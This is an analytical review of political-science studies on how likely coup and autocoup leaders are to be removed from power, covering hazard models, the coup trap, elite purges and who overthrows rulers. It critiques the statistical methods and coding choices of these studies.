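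The gap narrows because nearly all of the usurper's extra danger comes early. Goemans's figures imply that, among autocrats who have lasted three years, those who seized power are no more likely than the others to be removed irregularly in the next two years (6.6% versus 7.3%).

The estimated coefficients allow a more exact calculation. With t in days, the usurper's hazard ratio is e^(6.748 − 0.929 ln t), which works out as follows:

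- 3.6 after one year
- 1.9 after two years
- 1.3 after three years
- 1.0 just before the end of the fourth year

Whether the threefold figure applies therefore depends on how long the ruler has been in power. It is about right for a general who took over last year, but much too high for one who took over a decade ago.

I wouldn't rely on the exact dates, though. Goemans assumed that the effect changes linearly with the logarithm of time, so the data could only determine the slope of the line. This formula gives a hazard ratio of 36 at thirty days and well under one after ten years, and both figures probably reflect the choice of formula more than the actual risk to rulers. The ratios are also nearly identical for every type of government because the model contains nothing that would let them differ. Few people have seized power and then governed a parliamentary democracy, so the row for that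 type is mostly extrapolation.

The drop in usurpers' risk of removal over time doesn't show that any individual usurper becomes safer. If half of all usurpers were weak and half were strong, and neither kind ever changed, the weak ones would fall in the first year or two, and the group's hazard would drop because only the strong ones remained. A group whose members became more secure could produce the same curve. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting, because in either case a usurper who has lasted four years is less likely to be removed soon than a new one. It matters a lot for judging whether a ruler's first-year purges or concessions made the ruler safer.

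The numbers in Goemans's study are best quoted from its tables, because the text gets one of them wrong. It gives a mixed-regime leader who entered by the rules a 15% chance of irregular removal in the first year. According to the table, that is the figure for a leader who seized power, and the figure for one who entered by the rules is 4.5%.

### Coups against autocoups

In a 2024 working paper, Zhu compared 141 leaders who took power by coup with 72 who extended their rule by autocoup. On average, the coup leaders lasted 5.4 years after the coup, and the autocoup leaders 10.8 years after the autocoup. Zhu then estimated two Cox models of being forced out. The coup leaders' hazard was 2.61 times that of the autocoup leaders in the model that used each country's conditions in the year the leader's spell began, and 2.42 times in the model that updated the economy, population and political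 violence each year.

These results look decisive, but the design has problems.

A coup leader's time in office is counted from the day of the coup, but an autocoup leader's is counted from when his lawful term would have run out. Xi Jinping had China's presidential term limits removed in 2018, but his spell as an autocoup leader begins in 2023. Fujimori's original term ran until July 1995, so the three years after his autocoup don't count. Officers plotted to overthrow him in November 1992, seven months after the autocoup. If they had succeeded, he would not have appeared in the data as an autocoup leader at all.

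**A takeover counts only if it lasts six months.** The rule applies to both groups, but it probably understates the risk more for coup leaders, since they face more danger in the first few weeks. Zhu argues that leaders who never consolidated power are unsuitable for this kind of analysis and would inflate the coup leaders' hazard. But like Sudduth and Bell's one-week minimum, the rule drops some of the usurpers in most danger. Time in office is still counted from the day of the coup, so every coup leader in the data has six months in which, by definition, he could not have fallen.

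Zhu reports that the first model, which produced the 2.61, violates the proportional hazards assumption, and relies on the second model, which passes the test. The second model updates the economy and other conditions each year, but it still gives coup leaders one hazard ratio for their whole time in power. It includes only 99 forced removals, so passing the test is weak evidence that the ratio is constant.

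The clock rule makes autocoup leaders look safer, and the six-month rule does the same for coup leaders. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

Zhu has since abandoned the conclusion. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis that the University of Essex made available in June 2025, repeats the analysis with a revised list of autocoups that has 83 attempts and 64 successes, down from 106 and 86. The thesis also adds leaders who took office by the rules and takes account of regime type. The yearly rates in this table are the number of removals divided by the number of yearly records.

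| | By the rules | Autocoup | Coup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | 1,506 | 58 | 152 |
| Forced out | 195 | 20 | 75 |
| Forced out per 100 years in power | 2.4 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Hazard ratio, conditions at the start | 1 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| Hazard ratio, conditions updated yearly | 1 | 1.22 | 1.26 |

Average tenure is now 6.6 years for coup leaders and 9.4 for autocoup leaders, so the gap has shrunk from more than five years to under three. In the last row, which Zhu treats as the main result, neither group differs significantly from leaders who came in by the rules, and the two groups barely differ from each other. This model also passes the proportional hazards test. The type of regime does predict removal, however. Leaders of military regimes have 3.17 times the hazard of leaders in dominant-party regimes, and leaders of personalist regimes, where power rests with one individual, have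 1.78 times the hazard.

Zhu emphasises that the finding depends on excluding leaders who lasted less than 180 days, but that exclusion can't explain the reversal because the working paper also applied a six-month rule. Even with those leaders excluded, coup leaders were forced out 7.5 times per 100 years in power and leaders who came in by the rules 2.4 times, a raw ratio of 3.1. Adjusting for regime type, income, growth and other conditions at the start of each leader's rule lowers the ratio to 1.77, and updating those conditions every year lowers it to 1.26.

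The estimate of 1.26 is not statistically significant, but its 95% range is roughly 0.9 to 1.8, so the data are consistent with coup leaders being slightly safer than other rulers or facing nearly double the danger.

Zhu writes in the introduction to the thesis's survival chapter that the analysis supports the original hypothesis, but in the abstract, results and summary that it doesn't. The claim in the introduction is apparently left over from the earlier version, so quoting it would probably misstate the finding. Zhu also appears to overstate the effect of economic growth, taking its hazard ratio of 0.13 to mean that one extra percentage point of growth cuts the risk of removal by 87%. The working paper measured growth by dividing income per head by its average over the previous five years. If the thesis does the same, a one-unit increase means roughly a doubling of income, and one percentage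 point cuts the risk by about 2%.

### Whether to adjust for the type of regime

Most of the disagreement between "over three times" and "no significant effect" comes from which leaders are compared. Zhu gets 1.26 by comparing a ruler who took power by coup with one who took office by the rules in the same type of regime, with a similar economy and a similar level of violence. In Argentina, that means comparing General Videla with his successor, General Viola. Both ruled a military regime, where presidents face a high risk of being removed by force, so it isn't surprising that their risks are similar.

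Argentina had a military regime in 1981 because Videla and his colleagues had overthrown the civilian government five years earlier. When a coup creates the type of regime that puts its leader in danger, adjusting for regime type removes part of the coup's effect from the estimate. Adjusting makes sense for factors that existed before the coup, like a country's poverty or its history of coups, but much less sense for a regime that the usurper built.

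The adjusted figure is the right one for someone who wants to know whether breaking the rules is dangerous in itself, apart from the kind of regime it tends to produce. An analyst judging a new coup leader's chances needs the total risk, including the part that comes from the regime the coup creates. I would start from the roughly threefold gap in yearly removals, raise it for the first few months, which Zhu leaves out, and let it shrink over the next three or four years, based on Goemans's model. The result would still be an average over very different seizures of power, and Sudduth and Bell, who separate them, find that some kinds don't make a ruler more likely to fall.

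## Which kinds of seizure leave a ruler more exposed

Some leaders seize power by defeating an army, while others only have to persuade a few colleagues to turn on the ruler. Sudduth and Bell argue that this difference predicts a new ruler's safety better than whether the entry broke the rules. They find that a dictator who has just overthrown the regime itself is less likely to lose power to outsiders than one who took over peacefully, and much less likely than one who came in through a reshuffle or a crisis. The advantage lasts for some years but doesn't extend to threats from the ruler's own circle.

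### What rivals learn from a seizure of power

A dictator needs a coalition of soldiers, officials and other supporters that is stronger than any rival's. Elections show roughly how much support a democratic leader has, but nobody knows how much a dictator has, because the government rigs elections or holds none, and people who dislike the ruler have good reason to cheer in public. Sudduth and Bell, following the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, give the example of East Germany, where opinion polls recorded a dramatic fall in support for the regime in the late 1970s and 1980s, but only senior officials could read them. The country might have become a democracy much earlier if the regime's opponents had known their own strength.

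Strong and weak dictators alike hold parades, control the news and win implausible election victories. Game theorists call this pooling. A would-be plotter therefore learns almost nothing about a dictator's strength from such behavior.

Overthrowing a government is a sign of strength that is hard to fake. The new ruler's supporters took a serious risk and won, so anyone thinking of using force against the ruler can expect to face the same people. A palace coup shows only that the new leader could win a fight among insiders, and it shows outsiders that the regime is divided. A peaceful succession reveals little about the new leader's strength, since a president's supporters don't automatically transfer their loyalty to the vice-president. Isabel Perón was vice-president of Argentina and her husband's chosen successor, and the army overthrew her less than two years after she took over.

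A seizure of power shows who supports the new ruler, but this evidence also goes out of date because rulers change their allies. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan in 1989 with the backing of Islamists such as Hassan al-Turabi, then broke with them and jailed Turabi. After that, the coup was a poor guide to who would defend him.

But the same pattern could arise without any signalling. A winning side often kills, jails or exiles the old regime's commanders, so a new ruler may face few challengers because few are left. The winner may also have won mainly because the loser was weak, as when Castro's guerrillas defeated Batista, whose army was already falling apart. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge their rivals when the elite's ability to stage a coup is temporarily low. The months after a successful coup are probably such a time, because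 officers who have just installed a ruler have little reason to attempt another coup right away.

Sudduth and Bell can't separate these explanations because they count only the challenges that succeeded. Their data don't distinguish a ruler whom nobody dared to challenge from one who crushed three uprisings. An analyst who only wants a forecast doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

### How they tested the argument

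The comparison is between dictators who took power by the rules, by replacing a regime (through a regime-changing coup, a rebellion or a protest movement), or by reorganization (through a reshuffling coup or a forced selection).

Sudduth and Bell also separate forced removals according to how the challengers deal with the ruler's supporters.

| Kind of removal | What it covers | Example | Should a show of strength help? |
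| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition competition | Outsiders beat the ruler's supporters through a regime-changing coup, a rebellion or mass protest | Protests drove Ayub Khan from power in Pakistan in 1969 | Yes |
| Coalition circumvention | Opponents get round the supporters by using an assassin or a foreign army | Vietnam overthrew Pol Pot in Cambodia in 1979 | Hardly |
| Coalition collapse | Members of the ruler's own government replace the ruler by a reshuffling coup or a legal process | A faction of Malaysia's ruling party forced out the prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, in 1970 | Hardly |

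Assassination shows why circumvention is a separate risk from a weak coalition. One of Laurent Kabila's bodyguards killed him in Congo in 2001, even though his coalition was strong enough for his son to take over and rule for 18 years.

The data cover the 773 non-democratic leaders of 1950 to 2016, minus the 93 placeholders, with one row for each year a leader was in power, 3,613 in all. Each row has one of six outcomes: the leader stays, falls in one of the three ways in the table, resigns voluntarily, or dies a natural death. Sudduth and Bell use a multinomial logit, a model that estimates the chances of all six outcomes together so that they add up to 100%. They adjust for income, growth, civil war, recent results in international conflicts, the size of the army, the leader's age, and whether the regime is a monarchy, a military dictatorship or one with a ruling party.

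### How much safer, and for how long

For removal by outsiders, the model has this form:

ln(chance of falling to outsiders ÷ chance of staying) = a + b × entry + c × entry × ln(years in office) + other factors

The coefficient b shows how much worse each kind of entry is than the baseline, which is leaders who replaced a regime. In the first year the logarithm of time is zero, so b is the whole difference. It is 1.885 for leaders who came in by the rules and 2.575 for those who came in by reorganization. Raising e to these powers gives odds 6.6 and 13.1 times those of the baseline group. The 95% ranges are wide, at about 1.8 to 24 for entry by the rules and 4.6 to 37 for entry by reorganization, but both lie above one.

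The table shows each group's odds of falling to outsiders, as a multiple of the odds for a ruler who overthrew a regime and has been in office equally long. The coefficient c is negative for both groups (−0.510 and −0.776), so the gap between each group and those rulers narrows every year.

| Year in office | Entered by the rules | Entered by reorganization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
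| 3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

In their introduction, Sudduth and Bell write that leaders who replaced a regime are "three to five times less likely to be forced from power" than leaders who came in by reorganization. They don't show the calculation there, but most of the difference between that range and 13 must come from time. The coefficient of 2.575 describes only the first year, and the model's ratio is between three and five in years four to six. "Forced from power" may also include palace coups and assassinations, for which the two groups differ little in the first year.

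The difference between odds and probabilities explains much less. In an invented example, a ruler who overthrew a regime has a 1% chance of falling to outsiders in the first year, and 11% of rulers in each group leave in other ways. If the odds for the other group are 13.1 times as high, its rulers have a chance of about 11.5%, which is 11.5 times as high.

The protection stops being statistically significant after about nine years relative to leaders who came in by the rules, and after about eight relative to the reorganization group. It may still exist at that point, because the central estimates are above two, but they are no longer statistically distinguishable from one.

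The gap closes mainly because the rulers who overthrew a regime become less safe. With age and other factors held equal, their estimated odds of falling to outsiders are more than four times as high in the tenth year as in the first. Over the same period, the odds rise by about a third for leaders who came in by the rules and fall by a little over a quarter for the reorganization group. Ayub Khan, who took power in a regime-changing coup in 1958, was in his eleventh year when the protests forced him out.

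### The danger from the ruler's own side

Sudduth and Bell found no significant difference between the three groups in first-year removal by insiders, assassins or foreign powers. Their list of leaders includes some who overthrew a regime and then lost power to their own side within months. Chang Do-yong headed the junta that took over South Korea in May 1961, and Park Chung-hee, the officer behind the coup, pushed him out in July. Eduardo Lonardi led the coup against Juan Perón in Argentina in September 1955 and was out of office by November. Khondaker Mostaq Ahmad became president of Bangladesh after the coup of August 1975 and lasted less than three months.

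New rulers seem to recognize that commanders who helped them seize power can be a threat. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied 289 senior figures in 32 ruling bodies that grew out of regime-changing coups between 1948 and 2000. Among the figures who controlled troops or security forces, rulers were more likely to purge those who had played a key part in the coup. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in July 1968 with two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, and removed both within a few years.

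Only 43 of the 773 leaders were removed by assassins or foreign armies, which is too few to show that the way a leader took office makes no difference to this risk. In the first year, a ruler who overthrew a regime has about six times a regular entrant's odds of being removed this way, with a 95% range from roughly half to 70 times. Sudduth and Bell suggest that a strong coalition may encourage opponents to look for ways round it, but their data neither confirm this nor rule it out.

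After three years in power, leaders who came in by reorganization are significantly more likely to fall to insiders than leaders who replaced a regime, although Sudduth and Bell predicted no difference. They play this down because the difference is missing at the start, when the signal should be freshest. That is a fair defence of the signalling argument, but an analyst watching a ruler in year four should still take the difference seriously.

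### Palace coups and crisis appointments are different risks

The reorganization group combines leaders who seized power from a colleague with leaders whom a frightened government appointed. Sudduth and Bell also estimated the types separately. The table shows relative odds calculated from their coefficients, with a value of 1 for a leader who came in by the rules and has been in office equally long.

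| How the ruler came in | Falls to outsiders, year 1 | Falls to outsiders, year 5 | Falls to insiders, year 1 | Falls to insiders, year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regime-changing coup | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Rebellion or protest | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reshuffling coup | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Forced selection | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.2 |

Forced selections account for much of the figure of 13. In the first year, these leaders' odds of losing power to outsiders are over four times as high as a regular successor's, while leaders of reshuffling coups face about the same odds as regular successors. Sudduth and Bell say this is unsurprising, because governments make forced selections when protests or an insurgency already threaten them. The new leader is in danger because of the crisis that produced the vacancy, which has little to do with signalling. By the fifth year,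 when the crisis has passed or brought down the regime, the extra danger from outsiders has disappeared.

Leaders of reshuffling coups still have first-year odds of falling to outsiders about seven times as high as those of leaders of regime-changing coups. This comparison is the cleaner test of the signalling argument, because both groups seized power by coup.

Leaders of reshuffling coups remain at risk from their own colleagues for longer. Between the first year and the fifth, their odds of falling to insiders drop by only about a third, compared with about three-quarters for leaders who came in by the rules, so the ratio in the table climbs to three. Rulers who gained office by showing that insiders could replace a leader seem to have trouble convincing those insiders that it can't happen again.

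Sudduth and Bell found a coup trap, in which one coup makes the next more likely, after reshuffling coups but not after regime-changing ones. Compared with leaders who came in without a coup, leaders of reshuffling coups had 2.2 times the odds of falling to another reshuffling coup. Leaders of regime-changing coups had about a sixth of the odds of falling to another regime-changing coup, and roughly average odds of falling to a reshuffling one. The idea of a coup trap is older. Londregan and Poole, whose 1990 result Goldring and Matthews quote, found that a successful coup raises the chance of another for up to six years.

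Bolivia illustrates the trap. On the paper's list, Ovando Candia, Torres, Banzer, Pereda Asbún and Padilla took power in succession by reshuffling coups between September 1969 and November 1978. Another coder might well count Banzer's coup as a change of regime, since he had right-wing support and overthrew Torres, a left-wing general. North Yemen is a counterexample to the finding that regime-changing coups protect rulers from further coups. Abdullah al-Sallal took power there by a regime-changing coup in 1962 and was overthrown by another in 1967, and his successor was overthrown by a third in 1974.

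The coup-trap estimates deserve a little less weight than the main ones because they come from a model of only one kind of exit. Sudduth and Bell themselves argue that such a model can't distinguish a secure ruler from one who is about to leave some other way.

### How far to trust the findings

Some checks support the main result. Treating natural deaths as unfinished spells barely changes the two key coefficients, to 1.893 and 2.580. When the model separates regime-changing coups from rebellions, the two give similar protection, but the rebellion estimate, which includes the few protest leaders, rests on only 31 people.

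A bigger worry is that a coup counts as regime-changing only if institutions change at once, which a secure ruler can manage more easily than a shaky one. A general who falls in the second week may not have abolished any institutions, and would count as a reshuffler. The category therefore favours rulers who were strong after the coup as well as during it, which would make regime-changing coups look more protective than they are. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, put more weight on whether the coup replaces the group that chooses leaders and decides policy, which is usually easier to judge on the day of the coup.

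The category also includes overthrows of both dictatorships and democracies. Goldring and Matthews count 147 dictators who took power through regime-changing coups between 1946 and 2020, 54 of whom overthrew a democracy. An elected government with no presidential guard and no informers in the barracks may be easier to topple than a dictatorship, so overthrowing one may be weaker evidence of the new ruler's strength.

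Individual cases contain errors too. Alfredo Stroessner took power in Paraguay in a coup he led in 1954, and General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew him in February 1989. Sudduth and Bell list Stroessner as a peaceful first selection who resigned voluntarily, yet they list Rodríguez as the leader of a regime-changing coup. Archigos codes both Stroessner's entry and his exit as irregular. One case can't change the results much. But although their two coders agreed 97% of the time, agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that both of them made.

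Later work has mostly used the finding as a premise without testing it. Goldring and Matthews, for example, cite it as a reason to expect rulers who changed a regime to be strong enough to purge. Zhu's *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares coup leaders with autocoup leaders but groups coups that changed the regime with those that didn't, so it doesn't test the distinction. The replication data for Sudduth and Bell's article have been on Harvard Dataverse since June 2023, so a researcher could re-estimate the models with a stricter definition of regime change.

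The closest challenge comes from Sudduth's own later work. Kim and Sudduth examined 310 coup attempts in 118 authoritarian countries between 1946 and 2010. Of these, 193 aimed to change the regime and 117 to reshuffle it. They found that parties and legislatures reduced reshuffling attempts but had no significant effect on regime-changing ones. In the 2018 models, by contrast, leaders with a ruling party have much lower odds of falling to either kind of coup, and the difference is far larger for regime-changing coups.

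Both findings could be true, because the 2018 models count successes and the later paper counts attempts. A ruling party might not deter outsiders from trying but still make their attempts fail. If so, a strong coalition could have the same effect, and rulers who overthrew a regime may face as many plots as anyone else but survive more of them.

### Squaring this with the threefold risk

Sudduth and Bell found that many usurpers are safer than average, while Goemans and colleagues found a threefold risk. These results seem contradictory, but they differ in several ways.

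The threefold figure compares usurpers with all other leaders, including those of stable democracies. Sudduth and Bell compare dictators only with other dictators, who are at much greater risk than leaders in general.

**The meaning of irregular.** Archigos has a single code for irregular entry, which would cover both Sudduth and Bell's 139 leaders who replaced a regime and their 95 leaders of reshuffling coups. Most of Sudduth and Bell's forced selections would count as regular entries in Archigos.

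Archigos counts any rule-breaking removal by domestic opponents. The protection that Sudduth and Bell found applies only to removal by regime outsiders, not to reshuffling coups or assassinations, which make up more than two-fifths of the forced domestic removals in their data.

Sudduth and Bell, like Zhu, adjust for features of the regime that a usurper often creates, such as military rule or the lack of a ruling party. In their main model, a ruler without a ruling party has nearly eight times the odds of falling to outsiders. A general who overthrows a regime and governs without a party therefore loses the whole advantage of 6.6 compared with a successor chosen by an established party. His odds of removal by insiders are about three times those of a civilian successor with a party behind him, because military rule and the lack of a party each roughly double them. This is close to the Archigos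 figure partly by luck, but it shows how both findings can be true.

The threefold figure is suited to comparing a leader with national leaders in general when an analyst knows only that the leader broke the rules to take power. Sudduth and Bell's estimates are better for judging where the threat will come from, once the analyst knows that the country is a dictatorship and how the ruler came to power.

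For a general who has just dissolved parliament, banned the old ruling party and set up a junta, the threefold gap is still the starting point for estimating overall risk. But he has less to fear from a rebellion or from officers outside the junta than other rulers of military regimes do, so the other members of the junta deserve most of the attention.

A general who replaces his chief but keeps the rest of the regime should get no such reduction in his estimated risk. That estimate also shouldn't fall over time as fast as Goemans's model implies. In that model, a usurper's extra risk is gone by the end of the fourth year, but in the fifth year leaders of reshuffling coups still have about three times the usual odds of being removed by insiders.

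The threefold figure does not cover vice-presidents or defence ministers whom a collapsing government has just put in charge, because their entry usually counts as regular. In Sudduth and Bell's data, these rulers have the highest first-year odds of losing power to outsiders.

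## Who removes rulers who seized power, and why they can

Rulers who lose power by force usually lose it to people who work for them. Goemans and colleagues count 501 leaders forced out by domestic opponents or foreign states between 1919 and 2004. Soldiers without foreign support removed 256 of them, just over half. Other government officials without foreign support removed 39, and rivals inside military governments removed 32. Rebels removed 43 and protesters 28, also without foreign support.

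Sudduth and Bell count 270 forced removals among the 773 dictators in their data. Reshuffling coups removed 83 and regime-changing coups 66. Protests removed 31, rebellions 28 and foreign overthrows 24, while assassinations and legal procedures such as impeachment removed 19 each.

The most quoted count comes from Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He found 316 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost it. Regime insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 dictators stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

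The table sorts all three counts into the same groups, with Svolik's 30 resignations under pressure placed alongside the uprisings.

| Who removed the leader | All leaders, 1919–2004 | Dictators, 1950–2016 | Dictators, 1946–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers, officials or colleagues | 334 (67%) | 168 (62%) | 205 (68%) |
| Protesters or rebels | 85 (17%) | 59 (22%) | 62 (20%) |
| Assassins | 24 (5%) | 19 (7%) | 20 (7%) |
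| Another state | 50 (10%) | 24 (9%) | 16 (5%) |
| Other | 8 (2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 270 | 303 |

The shares are close, but the sources aren't independent. Sudduth and Bell compiled their list of leaders partly from Archigos and partly from an earlier dataset of Svolik's.

Researchers also define "insider" differently. Svolik includes anyone in the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces, so a colonel in a provincial garrison counts. Sudduth and Bell treat regime-changing coups as the work of outsiders, and by their definition insiders carried out only 102 of the 270 removals, or 38%. An analyst who watched only the cabinet because of Svolik's two-thirds figure would miss many of the officers who overthrow governments.

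These counts all combine leaders who seized power with those who didn't. Svolik's 205 leaders include Nikita Khrushchev, whose party colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964.

Zhu's thesis gives too low a figure for irregular exits in Archigos between 1945 and 2015. It reports about 145, but Zhu's own earlier counts from the same dataset add up to 371.

### The coup trap

One explanation for usurpers' trouble with soldiers is the coup trap, in which one coup makes others more likely. Londregan and Poole (1990) tested this idea on 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*. Coups and poverty tend to occur together, so poverty might explain why some countries have a long series of coups. Londregan and Poole found evidence of the trap even after accounting for poverty.

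They also found a strong effect of income. The Globalist, an online magazine, describes a "classic study", almost certainly theirs, in which each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. At that rate, a country four times as rich as its neighbour would have 9% to 36% of its neighbour's risk.

The coup trap probably works through politics rather than slower growth. The magazine describes a circle in which poverty leads to coups and instability holds back growth, but Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups slow growth. A coup shows officers that they can overthrow a government, and a ruler who took power that way can't easily persuade them that it's wrong. The officers who lost also have a reason to try again.

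LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* describes a student project with a more recent estimate. A coup in the past five years was associated with a rise of about ten percentage points in a country's predicted risk. The strongest predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. This illustrates the main objection to the coup trap, which is that an army that dominates politics could stage two coups in five years without the first causing the second.

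Sudduth's results, from yearly records on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, are a more direct challenge. With income, type of regime and other factors held equal, a dictator who came in by coup had about a third the odds of other dictators of falling to a coup in the first year. The 95% range for that ratio runs from about a tenth to just under one. The advantage stops being statistically significant after about three years and disappears in the sixth. By the tenth year, the central estimate is that a coup leader's odds are 1.4 times those of other dictators.

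This is nearly the reverse of Goemans's 2008 model, in which a usurper's extra danger is greatest at the start and gone by the end of the fourth year. Some of the difference probably comes from how the two studies treat the first few weeks. Goemans measured time in days, so officers who fell within a month can have a large effect on the estimate. Sudduth uses yearly records, which don't separate a fall in the second week from one in the eleventh month. Sudduth also uses a list of coups by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least a week.

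As in Sudduth and Bell's models, a coup leader who governs without a party can lose the advantage. Dictators with a party had about a ninth of the odds of falling to a coup that dictators without one had. A coup leader without a party therefore has first-year odds of falling to a coup nearly three times those of a civilian successor with a party.

Both patterns could be real. A usurper might be in great danger for the first few weeks, then have two or three years in which few officers want to attempt another coup, and then face a growing threat from the army. Sudduth and Bell's results for leaders of reshuffling coups also point this way.

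### Promises that nobody can enforce

Svolik's explanation starts from the fact that dictators can't rule alone. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he depended on a coalition that his father had assembled from old comrades, business elites and Baath Party officials. Allies like these support a ruler in return for a share of power, but no court can make the ruler keep the bargain, so they can only enforce it by threatening to remove him.

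That threat works badly because dictatorships conduct much of their politics in secret, so the allies often can't tell whether the ruler is breaking the agreement. They may stage a coup over a misunderstanding, or hesitate while the ruler gradually takes more power. Svolik calls the ruler a "contested autocrat" as long as the allies can credibly threaten him, and an "established autocrat" once they can't. He expects few rulers to become established.

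Algeria shows how such a bargain can fail. Houari Boumédiène overthrew President Ahmed Ben Bella in 1965 and governed through a 26-member Council of the Revolution that included 22 army officers. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, whose support had been critical to the coup, took command of the army, and his faction gained influence on the council. By June 1967 Boumédiène was refusing to convene the council and making decisions in the cabinet, where he had a majority. On 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five council members, including Zbiri's deputy. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, but police and air force units loyal to Boumédiène stopped them.

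Every dictator has this problem, including one who inherited power, so it better explains why insiders do most of the removing than why usurpers are at special risk. It is particularly relevant to usurpers because they often abolish the institutions that could make a promise believable. Svolik argues that a ruling committee that meets regularly, with fixed rules about membership and decisions, helps the ruler's allies notice when the ruler breaks the agreement, and prevents some false alarms. China's Politburo Standing Committee and the Chilean junta under Pinochet both worked this way.

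Dictators with parties face a low risk of coups, which fits this argument, but it may also be that secure rulers are the ones able to build parties. Sudduth objects to the emphasis on secrecy because dictators often purge their rivals publicly. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. The allies in these cases knew what was happening and still did nothing, so something other than secrecy must have held them back.

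### Guards who can stand aside

A ruler needs an army that can defeat rebels and control crowds, but an army that can do this can also overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the usual account, rulers put preventing coups first and accept the risks of a competent army only when they face a strong threat from outside the regime.

Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), argues that this overlooks how an army can also betray a ruler by staying in barracks during a rebellion or uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk their lives for the old ruler. A strong army may therefore do little to protect a ruler from outsiders, even if it never plots a coup. Paine makes an exception for radical movements that threaten the whole elite, because the officers would then fall with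 the ruler.

Nicolae Ceauşescu fell from power in Romania after the army deserted him. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 turned against him at a rally his own government had called. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. The protests spread, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. The outcome depended on the soldiers, although Svolik treats this as a case of a ruler falling to the masses. Some removals in the "protesters or rebels" row of the table are probably similar, in which case the counts understate the army's part.

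Direct overthrow by soldiers is still a greater danger to rulers than desertion, even allowing for undercounted desertions. In Archigos, soldiers overthrew 260 leaders, with or without foreign support, while protesters and rebels removed 85. Even if the army had stood aside in all 85 of those cases, direct overthrow would be about three times as common as desertion. A defender of Paine's argument could reply that rulers weaken the armies they trust least, so the cases in which a strong army would have deserted them never occur.

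Officers can also misjudge the movement they are letting win. Iran's generals declared the army neutral in February 1979, and the revolutionaries executed many of them. Paine's exception depends on what officers believe about the rebels at the time, which is hard for an outside analyst to observe.

The problem is worse for a usurper, because the army has already failed to protect one ruler, whether it joined the plot or just let it happen. The problem exists only while rulers need armed people to protect them, so AI that could do that work might matter.

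### Purges in the first years

If allies are so dangerous, it is puzzling that rulers ever succeed in purging them. Some rulers try and fail. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours, Musharraf's supporters had seized the main government buildings and arrested Sharif.

Sudduth explains the difference with a simple model of a ruler and a group of officers. A coup would succeed with probability p₁ now, or p₂ later if the ruler does nothing. The ruler chooses the severity of a purge, c. Purges take time to work because dismissed officers still have friends in the barracks, so a coup launched immediately still succeeds with probability p₁. If the officers wait, the purge cuts their chance to p₂/(1 + c).

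A successful coup is worth π to the officers, which is less than the whole prize because fighting destroys some of it. They can expect p₁π from acting now. If they wait, the ruler will later offer them just enough to keep them from rebelling, which is p₂π/(1 + c). They therefore put up with the purge as long as

p₁ ≤ p₂/(1 + c), or c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of success today but a 50% chance in two years. A purge of severity 1.5 would hold the later chance at 20%, making the officers' temporary weakness last. The ruler will carry it out only if the loss it causes is smaller than the loss it prevents, π(p₂ − p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success now and later. If the officers are stronger now than they expect to be later, they have a reason to strike at once, and a purge only adds to the ruler's losses.

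If officers are weakest just after a successful coup, we would expect new coup leaders to purge early. Sudduth tested this with news reports about purges of officers and security ministers. Sudduth counted only purges of potential threats, such as popular commanders, critics of the ruler's policies or suspected plotters, and excluded punishment of officers who had fought against the coup. Purges took place in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years.

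Coup leaders had three times the odds of other dictators of carrying out a purge in their first year in power, and 1.9 times the odds in their third. The difference was no longer statistically significant after about six years. Excluding purges of people with ties to the old government lowers the first-year odds ratio only to 2.4, so coup leaders also purge people who helped them seize power.

In Sudduth's main example, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan by coup in May 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. Sudduth dates the dismissals to a few months after he took power, but they came about eighteen months after, in November 1970. One of the three, Major Hashem el Atta, attempted a coup in July 1971. His men held Khartoum for three days, but the coup failed because other forces stayed loyal. Nimeiry's supporters freed him, and he had Atta executed. In the model,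 both sides know the odds, so neither a failed coup like this one nor a disastrous dismissal like Sharif's should happen.

The news reports are also a weak point. Sudduth dropped ten countries, including North Korea and Afghanistan, because there wasn't enough information to code them, and purges in other closed countries could easily have gone unreported.

The results support the claim that coup leaders purge when they are relatively safe, but they don't show that purging makes them safer. Dictators who carried out a purge had about one and a half times the odds of falling to a coup in the same year as those who didn't, though the difference isn't statistically significant. A coup leader's odds of falling to a coup are also about 2.4 times as high in the tenth year as in the first, despite the early purges. The odds might have risen faster without the purges, but the data don't show that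 they would have.

### What changes after a failed coup

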